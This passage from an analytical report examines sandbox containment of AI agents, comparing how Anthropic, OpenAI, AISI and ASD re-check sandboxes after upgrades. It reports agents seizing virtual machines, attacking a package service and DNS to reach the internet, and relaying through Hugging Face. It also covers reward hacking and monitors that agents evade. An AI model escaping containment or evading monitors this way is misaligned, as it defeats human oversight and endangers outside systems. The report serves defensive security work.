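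An engagement often begins because there is a new model to test, so the escape test is tied more closely to model changes than to infrastructure changes. Repeating the test for each model makes sense because newer models don't always behave better. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the victims trust) more often than earlier OpenAI models. But if an operator upgrades the sandbox between engagements, nobody runs the escape test until the next engagement.

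### Reviewing changes, and the freeze of April 2026

Anthropic's automated review of infrastructure code is the only one of these practices that an upgrade triggers directly. The review runs before a change merges into the code that sets up the company's machines and networks. An engineer who attached the shared cache by editing that code would trigger a review.

Anthropic lists this review among its controls on AI agents that work inside the company. It may mainly be meant to catch harmful changes that an agent writes, which could look quite different from a well-meant change that makes a threat model false. The reviewing software would need the rule that nothing should survive a run in order to flag the cache. The review also can't cover an environment that another company operates, a port that somebody opens by hand, or an outside service that changes on its own.

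In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. These environments provide the tasks, tools and scoring for reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge every one that the automated monitors flagged.

Anthropic had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Staff traced the fault to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had become messy over time, much like configuration drift.

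During the freeze, Anthropic overhauled the software and introduced a specification that all rewards and environments must meet. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to pass the new review before training could use it again. The new review flagged over 10% of the environments in production.

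That figure gives an idea of how much a full re-check can find when changes have outpaced review. But it combines broken tasks, misconfigurations and reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly, so it doesn't show how many environments, if any, had a containment fault. An ordinary upgrade wouldn't cause another freeze, but reviewers can now compare later changes with the specification.

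Faulty training environments can also make a model harder to contain. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than the same model without that training. Anthropic deliberately used a high concentration of bad environments, and another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would have this effect. It does suggest that containment plans should include a review of training environments, even though the April freeze did not help with the evaluations that Irregular ran.

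### OpenAI's network limits and automated tests

OpenAI's action plan allows for the possibility that agents will take over a machine or service. OpenAI reports that this happened on 9 July, when two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their test sandbox. The second agent then tried to reach the internet. Outbound controls stopped it, but it got out by attacking the package service.

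The plan therefore adds several layers. High-risk or untrusted code from a model must run in virtual-machine sandboxes. Separate controls in the sandbox and the wider computing cluster limit where the code can connect, and others are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still contact.

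These are permanent protections rather than reviews triggered by an upgrade. With them in place, one mistaken change should no longer be enough to open a route, but only while the layers remain independent. If engineers generate both sets of network rules from one template, for instance, an error in the template could weaken both.

High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service for specific work, and other research can get live access case by case. In May, agents in an unrelated research workload used OpenAI's existing web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for reaching other sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. The May incident is still a good reason to test that any service meant for reading web pages refuses attempts to change anything on them, and to retest it after each update.

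OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to regularly test its research environments, including their software, configuration and supporting services. It aims to validate "critical security invariants" more often. Other additions include automated probers, which regularly test whether controls work as intended, and tripwires, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

A prober works well for ordinary upgrades because it doesn't have to be triggered by a change. If it tries a forbidden route every hour and an upgrade opens that route, staff should find out within about an hour, rather than at the next six-monthly test that the payment-card rules require of service providers. But OpenAI's plan doesn't include the frequency of its tests, a list of the invariants or any results. In August, much of the work was still in development, and continuous testing through attacks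 by AI agents was still a goal.

On 7 July, AISI published a similar exercise, in which its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. AISI's own incident began eighteen days later, but a search for misconfigurations wouldn't have prevented it, because staff had granted the internet access deliberately.

### What AISI changed after its incident

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, lists these as tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a reassessment of how AISI designs evaluations and their environments. Several teams worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency.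 AISI has made all three changes and can resume most of its evaluations.

AISI describes this as the first phase of continuing work, and it had not yet cleared every evaluation to restart. Reassessing the design is probably the most relevant change, since AISI's mistake was to keep an old judgment about internet access while models improved. But the new judgment can go out of date in the same way unless something prompts staff to revisit it. AISI says it has also worked on how it makes risk decisions during evaluations, which might provide that prompt.

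In June, AISI released its *Engineering Playbook*, a public guide to building evaluation systems, which rightly recommends matching containment to the risk of the work. AISI called the guide a snapshot and promised to update it as its methods evolved. The announcement doesn't identify any event, such as a new model or an upgraded sandbox, that should prompt a team to recheck whether containment still fits the risk.

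AISI now wants to develop shared practices with the companies. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI isn't trying to impose requirements, though its work could later inform formal technical standards. For now, a lab can decide for itself whether an infrastructure upgrade calls for a new review, except where existing rules apply.

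### The Australian guidance and Perplexity's sandbox

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The publication is for organisations that test AI's hacking abilities or prepare to use AI in cyber defence. It concentrates on higher-risk tests, such as those in which agents can run code, use networks or operate with reduced safeguards.

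ASD's summary recommends four key actions:

- Work out in a threat model how an agent might abuse its tools, permissions or network connection.
- Restrict what agents may do, and give them short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly.
- Test emergency shutdown procedures.
- Fix vulnerabilities, and use lessons from incidents and evaluations to improve later tests.

In these actions, ASD does not specifically tell teams to repeat their threat modelling after changing the environment. The last action names incidents and evaluations as the occasions for improvement. But upgrades often change the tools, permissions and network access that ASD wants teams to examine, so repeating the first action after an upgrade would be reasonable. Teams also need to repeat the shutdown test, because the old shutdown procedure might not reach every running agent on a new runtime or network.

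Short-lived credentials are useful even if nobody does a review, because temporary access that an engineer grants during an upgrade and forgets to withdraw will still expire. ASD also cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Its guidance doesn't cover production systems, so it wouldn't apply to a change like the one to Claude Cowork's design.

In October, Perplexity, an AI search company, released the sandbox it had been using against rogue agents as open-source software. The company says the sandbox can keep AI agents contained (Albergotti, 2026, *Perplexity to give away its AI security software*). Publishing the code makes re-review easier because outside developers can compare versions and test each one, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Docker Engine's code was also public during the five years when the plug-in fix was missing. Tests by the sandbox's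 developer also can't cover the network, storage and credentials that each user connects to it.

### Which checks an ordinary upgrade would trigger

An ordinary upgrade here means a planned infrastructure change, such as a new runtime version or a shared cache, that does not involve an incident or a new model.

| Practice | What starts it | Does an ordinary upgrade start it? | Results published |
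|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's isolation check | Every hacking evaluation | No, but the next evaluation's check covers it | None |
| Anthropic's supervised escape test | A new engagement | No, it waits for the next engagement | None |
| Anthropic's infrastructure code review | Every change to that code | Yes, if the upgrade changes the code | None in the August post |
| Anthropic's training-environment freeze | A build-up of faults in April 2026 | No | Over 10% flagged, with no breakdown |
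| OpenAI's network limits and virtual machines | Always in force | No | None in the plan |
| OpenAI's automated tests and probers | Regular intervals, length not stated | No, but the next test may cover it | None in the plan |
| AISI's security changes | The incident of July 2026 | No | Completion of the three changes |
| ASD's key actions | Planning a test; lessons from incidents and evaluations | Not explicitly | Not applicable, as this is guidance |

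The checks that run whether or not anything has changed may be more dependable than the code review. The code review works only if the reviewer understands how a change affects the threat model, whereas a prober or a check before an evaluation can detect the effect even if nobody knows the cause. But the code review happens before the upgrade goes live, so an operator with enough staff would want both.

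The lack of published results makes it hard to judge how well any of this works. Labs have a good reason to withhold details of a weakness, especially one they haven't fixed. But without revealing a technique, they could publish how many invariants they tested, how many tests failed after an upgrade and how long repairs took. Anthropic did roughly this for training environments when it published its 10% figure.

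### The cost of stopping to check

Full re-checks interrupt work for too long to be practical after every runtime update. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still waiting for manual review or an updated monitor. AISI stopped its highest-risk evaluations for about two months, which presumably left the government knowing less about new models.

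Delaying upgrades can also weaken security. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding its package service in July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. If every upgrade had to wait for a long review, more machines would run with known flaws.

The simpler tests don't have this problem. A script can try a few forbidden connections and look for another run's files in minutes, so an operator can run it after every change, including an urgent patch. The supervised escape test takes much more staff time, so it seems reasonable to reserve it for new models and for upgrades that change what separates the agent from the host or add a service the agent can contact.

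Stopping an evaluation can also become less disruptive. OpenAI is building tools that let staff stop evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. If the on-call staff on 27 June could have stopped ExploitGym without disrupting anything else, they might have been more willing to do so.

### Alerts that people dismiss

Better detection helps only if people act on the warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and trying to make the warnings more accurate. Both changes are necessary because people will keep looking for reasons to dismiss warnings that are usually wrong.

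OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning and pages someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. It now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, staff correctly identified what the agents were doing but let the run continue. Under this rule, they should have paused it. But the June alert came from a network monitoring tool, so OpenAI's separate rules for escalating security warnings would need to be just as strict.

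A rule like this will stop some harmless runs, particularly in hacking tests, which could put staff under pressure to raise the threshold for a severe alert. Tests of invariants have an advantage here because their results need less interpretation. If a sandbox that should have no internet access gets a reply from an outside server, there is little doubt that containment has failed.

When Anthropic's new real-time classifier flags an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts someone, without waiting for a person to decide. Anthropic uses a modified version in training, because repeated exposure to the ordinary version could teach a model to evade it. This automatic response would be useful when an upgrade has misconfigured the sandbox and no one knows yet, but it still depends on the classifier recognising the attempt.

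### Routes and leaks that nobody has listed

AI testers can find routes that a fixed set of tests doesn't cover. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range, a practice network for simulated attacks, with strong security controls and no planted way in. Both Astra models found unintended routes through it in every completed run, without human help.

AISI ran the test on a cyber range, not a containment sandbox, and had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, but the result still supports using the strongest available model to look for unknown routes. It also shows how quickly a test result can become outdated. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, failed every attempt at the same range. A sandbox that held against Sol in the summer could therefore need a new test in December even if the sandbox hadn't changed.

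Operators can also overlook what an agent can learn without leaving its sandbox. In April, AISI reported running an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, identified one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Testing network connections would not detect this kind of leak. An upgrade could easily reveal more, for example through a more detailed error message or a new label on a shared disk.

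AI testing and fixed tests therefore work best together. When an AI tester finds a new escape route or leak, engineers can close it and add a fixed test for it. The fixed tests are quick enough to run after every upgrade, while the AI tester can spend longer looking for problems they miss. Even together, they cannot prove that a sandbox has no other way out.

### Whether sandboxing can be enough

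This uncertainty raises the question of whether sandboxing is sufficient to contain rogue agents. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, used that question as the title of an essay on 30 September, which he presents mainly as an attempt to referee other people's arguments. He notes that agents were still escaping their sandboxes. The week before, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing further reinforcement learning of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, to contact an outside chatbot.

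This happened about a month after OpenAI published its plan. The new network limits may have been incomplete, or OpenAI may not yet have applied them to that training run. Many network operators treat DNS as a routine supporting service, much as OpenAI had treated its package service. OpenAI responded better this time, catching the agent and pausing the training.

The incidents don't provide a clean test of sandboxing. In the Claude and AISI cases, the agents already had internet access, so their sandboxes weren't blocking the route that mattered. OpenAI's agents broke through real barriers, but they had a shared service with an internet connection to attack. Nobody has published a comparable test of a sandbox with no shared services and no outside connection except to the model. Such a sandbox would probably contain agents much better, but many tasks couldn't run in it.

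OpenAI and Anthropic are now supplementing sandboxing with monitors and trying to make their models less willing to take harmful actions. Anthropic points out that containment and monitoring don't address why a model took such actions. Training a model can reduce how often it tries to escape, but a lab can't assume that training will work for an unreleased model whose behavior the lab is still measuring.

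If monitors are part of the protection, they belong in the threat model, and an upgrade can break them too. Moving an agent into a virtual machine hid its activity from some companies' security software, and io_uring let programs avoid some older monitoring tools. After an upgrade, an operator can test the monitor by running a harmless but forbidden action inside the sandbox and checking that the alert reaches the person on call.
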